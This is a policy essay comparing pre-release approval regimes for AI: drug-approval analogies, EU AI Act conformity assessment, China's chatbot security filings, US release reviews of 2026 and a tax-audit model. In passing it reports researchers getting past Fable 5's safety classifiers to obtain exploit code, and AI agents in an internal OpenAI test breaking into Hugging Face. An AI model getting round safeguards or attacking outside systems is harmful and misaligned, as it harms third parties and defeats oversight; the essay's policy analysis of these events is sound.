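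In 2020, by contrast, regulators approved vaccines unusually fast. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that the net benefits were unprecedented. In the formula, b was very large, and each day saved was worth far more than usual.

Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, asked how the standard of proof for drugs should vary with the disease. Clinical trials usually allow an ineffective drug a 2.5 per cent chance of approval. They assigned costs to false approvals and false refusals, using data on the death and disability each disease causes in the United States. They then calculated the trial size and approval threshold that would minimise expected harm to patients for 25 of the 30 leading causes of death.

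| Disease | Best chance of approving an ineffective drug |
|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 16.6% |
| Heart disease caused by high blood pressure | 8.1% |
| Prostate cancer | 1.2% |

Someone dying of pancreatic cancer loses little by trying a drug that fails but may lose years if the FDA rejects one that works. Weighing the harms of these two errors suggests that the usual approval standard is far too strict for pancreatic cancer and slightly too lenient for prostate cancer. The results depend on the weight given to each error, which patients and drug companies might judge differently. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) later published a version of the analysis using the same approach.

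An AI regulator could similarly accept weaker evidence for a model that helps find treatments for a fatal disease than for one that writes advertisements. But while a cancer patient who takes an experimental drug accepts the risk herself, the victims of a cyberattack carried out with an AI model may never have used the model or gained anything from it. Their interests would justify a stricter standard than the model's users would choose.

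### The free-market case against approval

Opponents such as Thierer and Chilson expect approval to slow the whole industry. Carpenter and Ezell list the alternatives that libertarian writers prefer, including self-regulation, a legal duty of care and lawsuits, all of which let a product reach the public without waiting for official approval. Officials may also be too cautious. The victims of a bad drug can be identified, and newspapers and congressional committees will ask who approved it. People who die waiting for a good drug usually never learn that it could have saved them, so an official who wants to avoid blame has a reason to refuse or delay approval.

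Peltzman also considered whether a trustworthy public test might have increased demand for new drugs enough to encourage more of them, since buyers before 1962 had reason to distrust manufacturers' claims. The number of new drugs fell instead, so if approval did create confidence, that was not enough to offset the burden it placed on manufacturers.

Carpenter and Ezell reply that approval can be used alongside the alternatives. American drug companies, for example, need FDA approval and can still be sued. A court cannot make a company pay more than it has, and damage of $100 billion would bankrupt most companies. Their shareholders would lose no more from a disaster ten times as large, so the threat of a lawsuit gives them too little reason to prevent one. Competition also gives companies too little reason to prevent harm to others, because customers may be happy with a chatbot that helps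 somebody else attack a power station.

The case for approval before release is stronger for models that could cause very large or irreversible harm than for AI in general. If an ordinary office program fails, its customers can stop using it and sue a company that can pay. The AI Now Institute, which takes no position on whether to create an AI agency, concedes that the FDA's requirements have hindered competition between drug firms.

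Some opponents also fear that firms will move to countries with looser rules. The history of drug regulation gives some reason to doubt this. European countries long had weaker requirements than the United States, but they moved towards the American standard, and many observers now consider Europe's rules the stricter of the two. But drug companies had to satisfy the FDA to sell in America wherever they were based, while someone abroad can download an AI model without anyone's permission.

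Carpenter and Ezell would let an approval system develop from lighter rules, such as registration and incident reports, just as the FDA's powers grew out of the 1906 law. Officials would learn what to test before they had the power to block anything, which would reduce both kinds of error. The drawback, as they acknowledge, is that the worst harms from AI might be hard to recover from. After the Massengill poisonings, by contrast, Congress could respond within a year, and the FDA could send inspectors to collect the remaining bottles.

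## Certification before market entry in the European Union and China

The European Union and China run the two largest systems that require some AI to pass an assessment before it reaches the public. The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, but its rules for high-risk products do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. China has required public chatbots to undergo a security assessment since August 2023.

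### How a hiring program gets a CE mark

The AI Act takes its method, conformity assessment, from European product law, which requires the maker of a lift or a medical device to show that the product meets legal requirements before selling it. The Act requires this assessment only for systems it classes as high-risk. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and imposes little on most other AI.

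The hiring program from the earlier example would be high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk system. Recruitment is one of the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, along with education, credit scoring and policing. A system on the list can avoid the high-risk label if it does only a narrow task, such as converting CVs to a common format, and does not materially influence the decision. A program that ranks applicants does more than a narrow task, so it would not qualify for this exemption.

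The developer must then identify how the program could harm people's health, safety or rights, reduce those risks, and test the program against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. The Act does not set the largest acceptable gap between ethnic groups, so the developer chooses a figure unless a technical standard supplies one.

A fairness test also needs data on ethnic origin, which European law normally restricts. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus, lets a developer use such data to find and correct bias if other data, including artificial data, would not be enough. The developer must limit access to the data and delete them once it has corrected the bias.

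The results go into a technical file, which describes the program's design, training data, tests and arrangements for human oversight. Smaller companies may use a simplified form. The developer also needs a quality-management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products.

Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a hiring program does the conformity assessment itself. It checks that its quality-management system meets the Act's requirements, that the technical documentation shows the program meets them too, and that its design process and monitoring plan match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark and registers the program in an EU database. It does not need an official's approval to start selling. Authorities may ask for the documentation later, and the developer has to repeat the assessment if it substantially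 modifies the program.

The CE mark on a hiring program is the developer's own statement that it followed the law. The EU AI Act requires the developer to write the kind of justification that Malgieri and Pasquale wanted, but it doesn't require anyone outside the company to approve it.

### Which products need an outside assessor

In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026), Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues mapped the procedures for each kind of high-risk product. They work for Germany's accreditation body, which checks that certifiers are competent.

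| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit, policing and the other uses in Annex III, except biometrics | The maker |
| Biometrics, such as identifying people at a distance or inferring their emotions | The maker, if it fully applies official standards; otherwise a notified body |
| AI in products such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever the law on that product requires, often a notified body |

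A notified body is a private organisation that a member state has authorised to carry out these assessments. Among the Annex III uses, only biometrics can require one, so makers assess most kinds of system on that list themselves. The Act's preamble justifies this on the grounds that existing certifiers are experienced in product safety and that the risks here are different in nature. An engineer who inspects lifts may not know how to check a hiring program for discrimination. The preamble describes the arrangement as suitable for an initial phase, and the Commission can extend outside assessment to the other uses.

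It is reasonable not to require certification by people who cannot judge the product. But the European Union therefore relies on makers to assess their own systems, including hiring programs, which can harm people who are not the maker's customers.

Jacobs and colleagues find a different gap in the rules for physical products. AI that serves as a safety component counts as high-risk only if the older law on the product requires an outside assessment. Lawmakers wrote many of those laws without AI in mind, so adding AI can make a product more dangerous without changing its class. Jacobs and colleagues cite, for example, some custom-made medical software, which may guide life-and-death decisions but needs no outside assessment because it is made for one patient and not implanted.

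Where the law requires a notified body, one must be available. *Notification*, a guide from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains that a national authority must verify an organisation and then notify the Commission and the other member states before the organisation may assess anything under the Act. The Commission must publish a current list of these bodies, according to the European Commission's *Article 35*, so a buyer can check whether a certificate's issuer is on it.

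In March 2026 the testing company DEKRA (2026) announced that it was the first organisation accredited to assess biometric AI under the Act. Accreditation is evidence of competence, but DEKRA also needs notification before its assessments count. The previous autumn, an association of notified bodies for medical devices had warned that a shortage of assessors could "massively hinder" the Act, Taylor (2025) reported in *Euro Roundup*. The association's members would gain from faster authorisation, but the Commission and Parliament had their own reasons to worry about capacity. The omnibus now lets existing notified bodies for medical devices and several other products assess the AI in those products without first obtaining a separate authorisation, if earlier checks covered their independence and competence. They must apply for that authorisation by 28 January 2028.

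### The new timetable and the missing standards

The digital omnibus postponed the high-risk rules by 16 months for Annex III uses and by a year for AI in regulated products.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First bans on prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules; enforcement against developers of general-purpose models |
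| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk uses in Annex III, including hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk AI in regulated products |

The European Parliament and Council blamed the delay on late standards and on member states that were slow to set up their authorities. A harmonised standard turns a vague legal duty into technical steps, and the law presumes that a developer who follows it has met the duty. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the Commission asked Europe's standards organisations in May 2023 to deliver the standards by April 2025. The organisations missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first harmonised standard appeared in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

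That first standard covers quality management. A hiring company could use it to show that its procedures are sound, but would still have to decide for itself how to show that the program treats applicants fairly. The missing standards matter more in biometrics, where makers may assess their own systems only if they fully apply those standards. If the standards are still missing in December 2027, every maker of a high-risk biometric system will need an outside assessment, and the profession that would do this work is only now forming.

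Products already on sale get further relief. A developer that lawfully sells a hiring program before 2 December 2027 can keep selling it without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. For programs meant for public authorities, this exemption ends in August 2030. The rule spares companies from reworking old products, but it also gives them a reason to rush programs out before the deadline and then avoid redesigns, even ones that would make the programs fairer.

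Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are excessive and calls the omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real". She is largely right about the hiring program, since its developer will face nearly the same steps 16 months later. The change is more substantial for machinery manufacturers, because the omnibus moved their AI from the Act's own procedure to the law on machinery, which the Commission must now amend to provide similar protection.

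### General-purpose models and the AI Office

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model needs no CE mark, assessment by a notified body or permission before release. Its developer must document it, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must also notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents, but does not have to wait for the Commission to judge the test results before releasing it.

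The AI Office, a part of the Commission, enforces the rules. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to demand documents, carry out its own evaluations, request access to models and impose fines, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face shortly before the Office gained these powers, so it could not yet have forced OpenAI to open its models for inspection.

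Developers can follow a code of practice to show how they meet their duties. According to European Parliament Research, following the code does not give them the legal presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models.

The omnibus also made the AI Office the only supervisor of many finished products built on these models. It covers products made by the same corporate group as the underlying model, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The Office would supervise a hiring program that OpenAI sold based on its own model, while a national authority would normally supervise a similar program that a start-up based on OpenAI's model.

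For the products it supervises, the Office can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and order the company to preserve data. It can make a company's promises legally binding and charge the company for an investigation that finds a violation. The Office is also formally responsible for any outside assessment these products need before sale, but it must delegate the work to a notified body, which the company pays directly. This is the closest the Act comes to a central agency that approves AI products, and it will mostly concern biometrics.

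### What compliance might cost

The best-known estimate of the Act's costs comes from a 2021 study that Andrea Renda and colleagues prepared for the Commission. They listed the tasks the draft law would require, estimated the hours each would take and multiplied the hours by a wage. Their reference case was an AI system that cost €170,000 to develop. Meeting all the requirements from scratch would add about €29,000, or 17 per cent. A company with no quality-management system would also spend between €193,000 and €330,000 setting one up.

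The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposed much of the draft, used these figures to argue in 2021 that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. It also calculated that a business with a turnover of €10 million could pay up to €400,000 to bring one high-risk system to market.

Renda and colleagues replied that the 17 per cent applied only to high-risk systems, which they expected to make up between 5 and 15 per cent of all AI systems, and only to developers who were not already doing any of the required work. If a tenth of AI spending went to high-risk systems, the full 17 per cent would add only 1.7 per cent to total AI spending. They added that many companies already have a quality-management system. Their objection is convincing for the economy as a whole, but it does not remove the problem for a small company that sells only a hiring program and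 has no such system.

Both sides were working from a draft and estimated hours. Nobody can measure the real cost for high-risk systems until companies have to comply, and delays to the standards may have raised it. The European Parliament and Council concluded that the burden was heavier than expected.

### China's security assessment

China regulates AI services offered to the public. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing for any such service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice covers most public chatbots. Laboratories that only do research and companies that only use a model internally do not have to file.

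The provider applies to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. It submits its own security assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the service, then passes the case to the national regulator. Although the process is called a filing, providers must complete it before launch, so it works much like pre-market approval. An app that only connects to a model already on file can use a simpler registration.

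TC260-003, a technical document of February 2024, gives the pass marks, lists 31 risks and requires the provider to build three banks of questions. A national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025.

| Test | Questions in the bank | Questions sampled | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the answers acceptable? | At least 2,000 | At least 1,000 | At least 90% |
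| Does the service refuse forbidden questions? | At least 500 | At least 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Does it answer permitted questions? | At least 500 | At least 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

The provider must also check at least 4,000 items of training data by hand, and 96 per cent of them must be acceptable. These rules are far more exact than anything the EU has produced for a hiring program, but chance can still affect results near the threshold. A service that refuses 93 per cent of forbidden questions in the long run would pass a random test of 300 about one time in ten.

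Lawyers who prepare filings generally tell clients to allow several months. Baidu, the search company, unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but could not release it to the public until 31 August, although part of that wait was for the rules. The regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year, and 346 by the end of March 2025.

### The political part of the test

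The standard's first group of risks, which it describes as content that violates "core socialist values", enforces the political line of the Chinese Communist Party. It includes inciting people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, harming the country's image, and undermining national unity. The same group covers terrorism, ethnic hatred and pornography. Other groups cover discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of privacy.

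One effect is that the chatbot of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, declines to discuss the army's killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. A truthful answer on such a subject could count against a service in its assessment. But the third bank of questions tests whether a service will discuss permitted matters, including China's political system and history. Without it, a provider could pass by refusing to discuss politics at all.

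The 2024 document tells providers to pay attention to the dangers that worry Amodei and Hassabis, such as AI that might deceive people, copy itself or help make biological weapons. But it sets a question bank and pass mark only for political content, not for these abilities. A service could therefore do well on the political questions without anyone having tested it for the risks that might kill the most people.

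China shows that a state can turn its values into a test that companies will take seriously. Such a test can screen equally well for instructions on making a nerve agent and for criticism of the government, so even a precise test can be misused. The risk of misuse is greatest with categories such as harm to the national image, which an official can stretch to cover almost anything. This strengthens the case for limiting tests to a short list of named dangers like Amodei's, provided that courts could enforce the limit.

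China has separate rules for research. Since December 2023, universities, institutes and companies working in ethically sensitive areas of AI have had to set up an ethics committee and get its approval before starting a project. For a few kinds of work, including algorithms that can mobilise public opinion and highly autonomous systems that make decisions affecting safety or health, outside experts must also review the committee's decision. In August 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published draft rules specifically for AI. Under the draft, committees would have to consider fairness, human control and transparency, and service centres could carry out reviews for organisations without a committee. An organisation's committee reviews that organisation's own projects, much as a European developer assesses its own hiring program.

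### What the two systems have achieved

The EU cannot yet show that conformity assessment makes high-risk AI fairer or safer, because no hiring program has had to go through it. Even after December 2027, developers will assess their own programs and produce the technical files and declarations themselves. To learn how often these are wrong, authorities would have to retest a sample of programs and compare the results with the developers' declarations.

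China has shown that officials can review hundreds of services without stopping an industry. Officials accepted about 20 a month in 2024, and Chinese companies have kept releasing models that compete with American ones. But the regulator lists only the services it accepts, not failed or withdrawn applications, so outsiders cannot tell how many services the review kept off the market or how many of those were harmful.

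The review also does little to constrain a model once people can download it. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that it had retrained to answer the questions Chinese services avoid.

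## The United States' release reviews of 2026

No US law requires developers to get approval before releasing an AI model. Between June and August 2026, however, the Trump administration forced one company to withdraw two models, got another company to delay a third model, and wrote a procedure for reviewing later ones.

Anthropic imposed the first restriction voluntarily. In April, it announced that Claude Mythos Preview was exceptionally good at hacking. Through an arrangement called Project Glasswing, it gave the model only to selected organisations, which could use it to find and repair flaws in their software. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* traces the government's later actions to this announcement.

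### The order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack, and a voluntary framework through which developers could submit models. A model that scores above a certain threshold is a "covered frontier model". The order does not state the threshold, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, so a developer cannot tell from the text whether its model is covered. Because the test measures only hacking, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered, whereas Amodei's plan would test for both abilities.

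Under the order, the developer of a covered model could give the government access to it for up to 30 days before the developer plans to give it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government would help choose these partners. They would get the model before the public, so public release could come more than 30 days after the government first gets access, although news reports usually describe the period as the 30 days before public release. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days for the government's review, which industry representatives argued would slow releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

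The order sets no penalty for developers that don't take part. One clause states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Another states that the order creates no enforceable rights against the government, so a developer that disagreed with the NSA could not use the order to challenge the agency in court.

About a week later, Hsiao (2026) reported in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* that the administration had told the Commerce Department's testing body to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do.

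### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Classifiers miss some dangerous requests, so Anthropic set them to also block many requests that were probably harmless.

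Researchers at Amazon found a way around these safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. The government learned of their report, and at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States and even if the person worked for Anthropic. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a later lawsuit by a non-profit group, states that Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply. The company could not check its users' nationalities that quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone.

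In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It objected to recalling a product available to hundreds of millions of people on that basis. After more tests, Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tried, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

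If that is right, the bypass gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, and it is also the source for the claim that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, tested the safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

The company and the government then negotiated. On 26 June a second letter allowed selected American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also interrupts harmless programming work more often. The company promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, quick reports of serious bypasses, and computing power for official tests.

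Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June. He cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks" the models now presented, meaning the risk that they would reach the wrong users, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days. Lutnick also said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

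The two sides had no agreed standard for how serious a bypass must be before a model should come off the market. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass on four things: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker needs to make it useful, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first. Officials might have disputed that score, but both sides could have tested it.

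### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department used export-control law, which governs what American companies may send abroad. An "is-informed" letter lets the department privately tell a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department's letter cited a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and a regulation about goods that might reach military-intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

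The regulation fits the letter poorly because it concerns particular countries, while the letter covered foreigners from all countries, including allies. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines a more basic problem, which is that people who use Fable 5 send questions over the internet and get answers but never receive the model's weights or source code. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely was not an export. Mayer Brown adds that a bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power.

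The department could reply that access can amount to a transfer, because a rival can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. The Harvard essay counters by comparing model access to access to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. An engineer can, with difficulty, partly reconstruct the source code from object code, yet the rules do not treat showing object code to a foreigner in America as an export. The comparison makes the government's position look weak, although judges often defer to the government on national security.

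On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to cancel the directive. Lutnick withdrew it a week later. Just Security had argued that courts would immediately block any attempt to require permits for AI models without a statute. The Fable 5 case suggests that the courts' protection may come too late to matter. By the time the controls ended after 18 days, Anthropic had changed its safeguards and promised the government closer cooperation.

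### The delayed release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. It showed the model to the government first and, at the government's request, released it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Altman called this "bad news". OpenAI described the limited launch as a short-term step and said such a process should not become "the long-term default" (quoted by the risk-analysis firm RANE, 2026).

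OpenAI's announcement mentioned a request but no legal order. But two weeks earlier the government had taken a competitor's best models off the market, so OpenAI had reason to fear something worse than a delay if it refused. The government approved a broad launch on 8 July, and the model became public the next day, 13 days late, according to *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)*.

The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, and some observers wondered whether the export controls were part of it. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, thought the news of OpenAI's delay settled whether Anthropic was being singled out. The delay shows that the administration was willing to restrict other companies too, but it treated the two differently. OpenAI received a request and could still launch to a few customers, while Anthropic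 received an order with ninety minutes to comply. The difference may be because Anthropic's Fable 5 was already public, but outsiders can't check this without published criteria.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by their 1 August deadline. On 3 August a White House official told reporters that, although the framework was not classified, the government would not "broadcast" it to everyone. Techdirt reports that officials gave an overview to staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies. Coleman adds that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had reviewed a draft in July.

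Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended such meetings. Developers may submit closed models, whose weights they do not publish, and the government tests how well the models can hack. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that, according to the framework, nothing in it restricts open models after their release. The review therefore does not cover open models, which a government could never recall, or the leading Chinese models, many of which are open. A Brookings researcher told Axios that the administration seemed to fear a small group of American companies with closed models more than Chinese competition.

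Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework on 7 August and sued them on 1 September. By mid-September it had received 132 pages. Marcus (2026) found in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that officials had blacked out nearly everything of interest. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the Office of the National Cyber Director later refused to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

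| Step | Legal power | Test | Reason given | Way to challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April: Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview | None; the company's decision | The company's own | Hacking ability | No official decision to challenge |
| 12 June: withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export controls | No published test; a report of a bypass | National security, without details | Private talks; a customer's lawsuit |
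| 26 June: limited release of GPT-5.6 | None cited; a request | Unpublished | A short-term step while officials designed a process | Private talks |
| August: voluntary framework | Executive order; no statute named | Classified test of hacking ability | Security of critical infrastructure | No enforceable rights under the order |

### Licensing in all but name?

In the Center for American Progress article, Adam Conner calls the result the "functional equivalent of a licensing regime". He argues that the government now sets the standards for frontier models, chooses who gets them early and decides when the public may have them, and that the export controls implicitly threatened any company that declined to cooperate. In *The Many Open Questions*, published in October on the legal website Lawfare, Conner (2026) pointed out that the public still did not know which models the framework covers,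 who has access to it, or whether participating companies may also share models with foreign governments.

People who usually disagree with Conner about regulation have used similar language. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said in June that the voluntary programme was really an involuntary approval system. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) thinks the arrangement may be worse than an FDA for AI, which he also opposes. The FDA at least has an established process and must decide on technical grounds, under powers that Congress has defined. He argues that a system set up by Congress would also require officials to publish their reasons and allow appeals. No outsider knew what had made Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 too dangerous to release, or what would make them safe enough.

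The June order, which disclaimed any licensing, can be legally reconciled with the export controls imposed ten days later, though Conner sees a stark contradiction between them. The disclaimer covers only what that section of the order authorises, and another clause preserves the departments' existing powers, which the Commerce Department relied on for the controls. The disclaimer was therefore not a promise that developers could release their models freely.

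The letter of 12 June required a licence in the strict sense, but only for access by foreigners, and Anthropic could not separate them from its other users. The GPT-5.6 case looks more like pre-market approval without a legal ban behind it. How voluntary the August framework is depends on what the government would do if a company released a covered model without submitting it. After June, few companies will want to test this.

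NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* makes the opposite complaint, that the order did not go far enough. It argues that a mandatory system would need a government test that can detect when a model has become dangerous, and that the administration built one but refused to require anyone to submit models to it.

The companies mostly complained about unpredictability. Some in the industry even longed for a return to the Biden administration's style of regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Conner and Londoño also want Congress to write the rules. Conner would let the president restrict a model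 temporarily, subject to compulsory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional power to overturn the decision.

### The security case

The administration had a serious reason to act. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, and that Fable 5 is the same model behind safeguards. If a bypass had unlocked all of the model's abilities, anyone with an account could have used them. Officials who heard about a bypass three days after the launch could not have known immediately how narrow it was. Mayer Brown, which doubts much of the legal reasoning, accepts that the fear of foreign military-intelligence services using the models had a factual basis. Conner concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

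This argument is strongest for the first few days. Once testers could run Amazon's technique on weaker models and compare the results, the case for withholding Fable 5 from everyone depended on what they found, and the government has not published its evidence.

The plan to give trusted partners early access has a separate justification, which is that a hospital or bank that gets a powerful model before the public does can look for weaknesses in its own systems and repair them before criminals have the same tool. Anthropic had used the same reasoning in April. But the government and the developer choose which organisations benefit, and nobody has published the criteria. Conner imagines an administration giving the Republican National Committee early access before an election and denying it to the Democrats. He does not claim that this has happened, but under the present secrecy the public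 could not know if it did.

Some secrecy is sensible, because published test questions would be easy to train for, as Hassabis warned, and a list of the hacking skills that worry the NSA might help an attacker. Neither reason applies to what Protect Democracy asked for, which is the procedure, the names of the participants and the rules for choosing partners. Its lawsuit does not seek the classified tests and thresholds. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, adds that only the big companies have read the rules, so a smaller developer may have to prepare for a review without seeing them.

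### What the delays cost and what they prevented

The reviews were quick by the standards of other regulators. GPT-5.6's release was delayed by 13 days, whereas the FDA takes at least six months to review a new drug. In the earlier example of a model that could do $100 billion of damage, a 30-day review broke even if the chance of harm was 0.78 per cent. A 13-day review would break even at 0.45 per cent, with the other figures unchanged. The threshold does not fall in proportion to the delay, because wrongly refusing 2 per cent of sound models costs the same however long the review takes. This assumes that the faster review catches just as many harmful models, and nobody outside the government knows how many it catches.

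Withdrawing Fable 5 probably did more damage per day than delaying GPT-5.6, because customers had already started to rely on Fable 5. Malgieri and Pasquale made the same point about Italy's ban on Replika. Testing safeguards under a clear pre-launch rule might have caught the problem earlier, but testing alone was evidently not enough. Anthropic says that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch, yet Amazon's researchers found a gap within days.

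Nobody can say whether the interventions prevented an attack. If Fable 5 had stayed online, criminals might have used the bypass, or they might not have needed it because older models could do the same work. Even less is known about GPT-5.6, since neither OpenAI nor the government has said whether anyone found a problem during the extra 13 days.

A release review would not have covered the summer's most serious known incident, the attack on Hugging Face, because it began in an internal test. By 26 August OpenAI had published a 37-page report on what went wrong, and the outside research groups METR and Redwood Research had published their own analysis of about 1,300 records of the AI agents' activity. Protect Democracy argues that the people working to prevent a repeat cannot tell whether the government's framework tests for such behaviour.

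## Audits on the model of a tax authority

An agency modelled on a tax authority would ask each developer to report on a full year's work, including work it never released, whereas a release review covers one model at one moment. The agency would accept most reports without a visit. It would look for false ones by comparing them with other people's records and auditing a selection.

### How a tax authority checks returns

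An American taxpayer reports her own income and deductions, calculates what she owes and must keep records that support the figures. Her employer and her bank separately tell the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) what they paid her, and IRS computers compare those reports with her return. If the bank reported $900 of interest and she declared none, the IRS can send her a letter proposing more tax before any examiner has reviewed her return.

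The IRS audits only a small share of tax returns. Software scores each return by how likely an audit is to find unpaid tax, and the IRS also picks some returns at random. Random audits keep people with ordinary-looking returns at some risk of being audited, and they show how much evasion the scores miss. The IRS now uses AI to help choose whom to audit, according to GAO (2026), the auditing office of Congress. Money (2026) reports that the IRS has lost nearly a third of its audit staff.

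A careless understatement usually carries a penalty of 20 per cent of the unpaid tax, and fraud carries one of 75 per cent. The taxpayer gets the findings in writing and can dispute them within the agency and then in the Tax Court, normally before having to pay.

### An annual safety return

Several proposals contain parts of an "IRS for AI", though nobody appears to have proposed one under that name. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) would have developers report safety-critical information to government, industry and civil society. In August 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed that developers make confidential filings to the government. The government would publish yearly totals, order an examination when it had cause, and penalise violations. It would also assign some of the auditors, so developers would not choose all of their own.

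Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, come closest to using the tax system itself. They would tax activities such as data centres' electricity use, and they point out that governments already know how to collect and audit taxes and can check new filings against the records they hold on many AI firms. Even small companies file tax returns, so they would not have to build a compliance department from scratch for an AI tax. Congress can also pass tax laws by a simple majority, through a procedure called budget reconciliation. A safety return would raise no revenue, so Congress probably could not use that procedure to require one.

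No single proposal covers every step from return to appeal, so the right-hand column of the table combines these ideas with ordinary tax practice. Its details are illustrative.

| Step | Income tax | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Return | Income and deductions | Large training runs, safety tests and their results, incidents, internal use of unreleased models |
| Records | Receipts and accounts | Training logs, full test results, decisions to release |
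| Matching | Reports from employers and banks | Reports from cloud companies, chip sellers and victims of incidents |
| Selection | Risk scores and random choice | The same, applied to companies, models and individual tests |
| Penalty | A share of the unpaid tax | A fine larger than the expected gain from the violation |
| Appeal | Review by the agency, then a court | The same |

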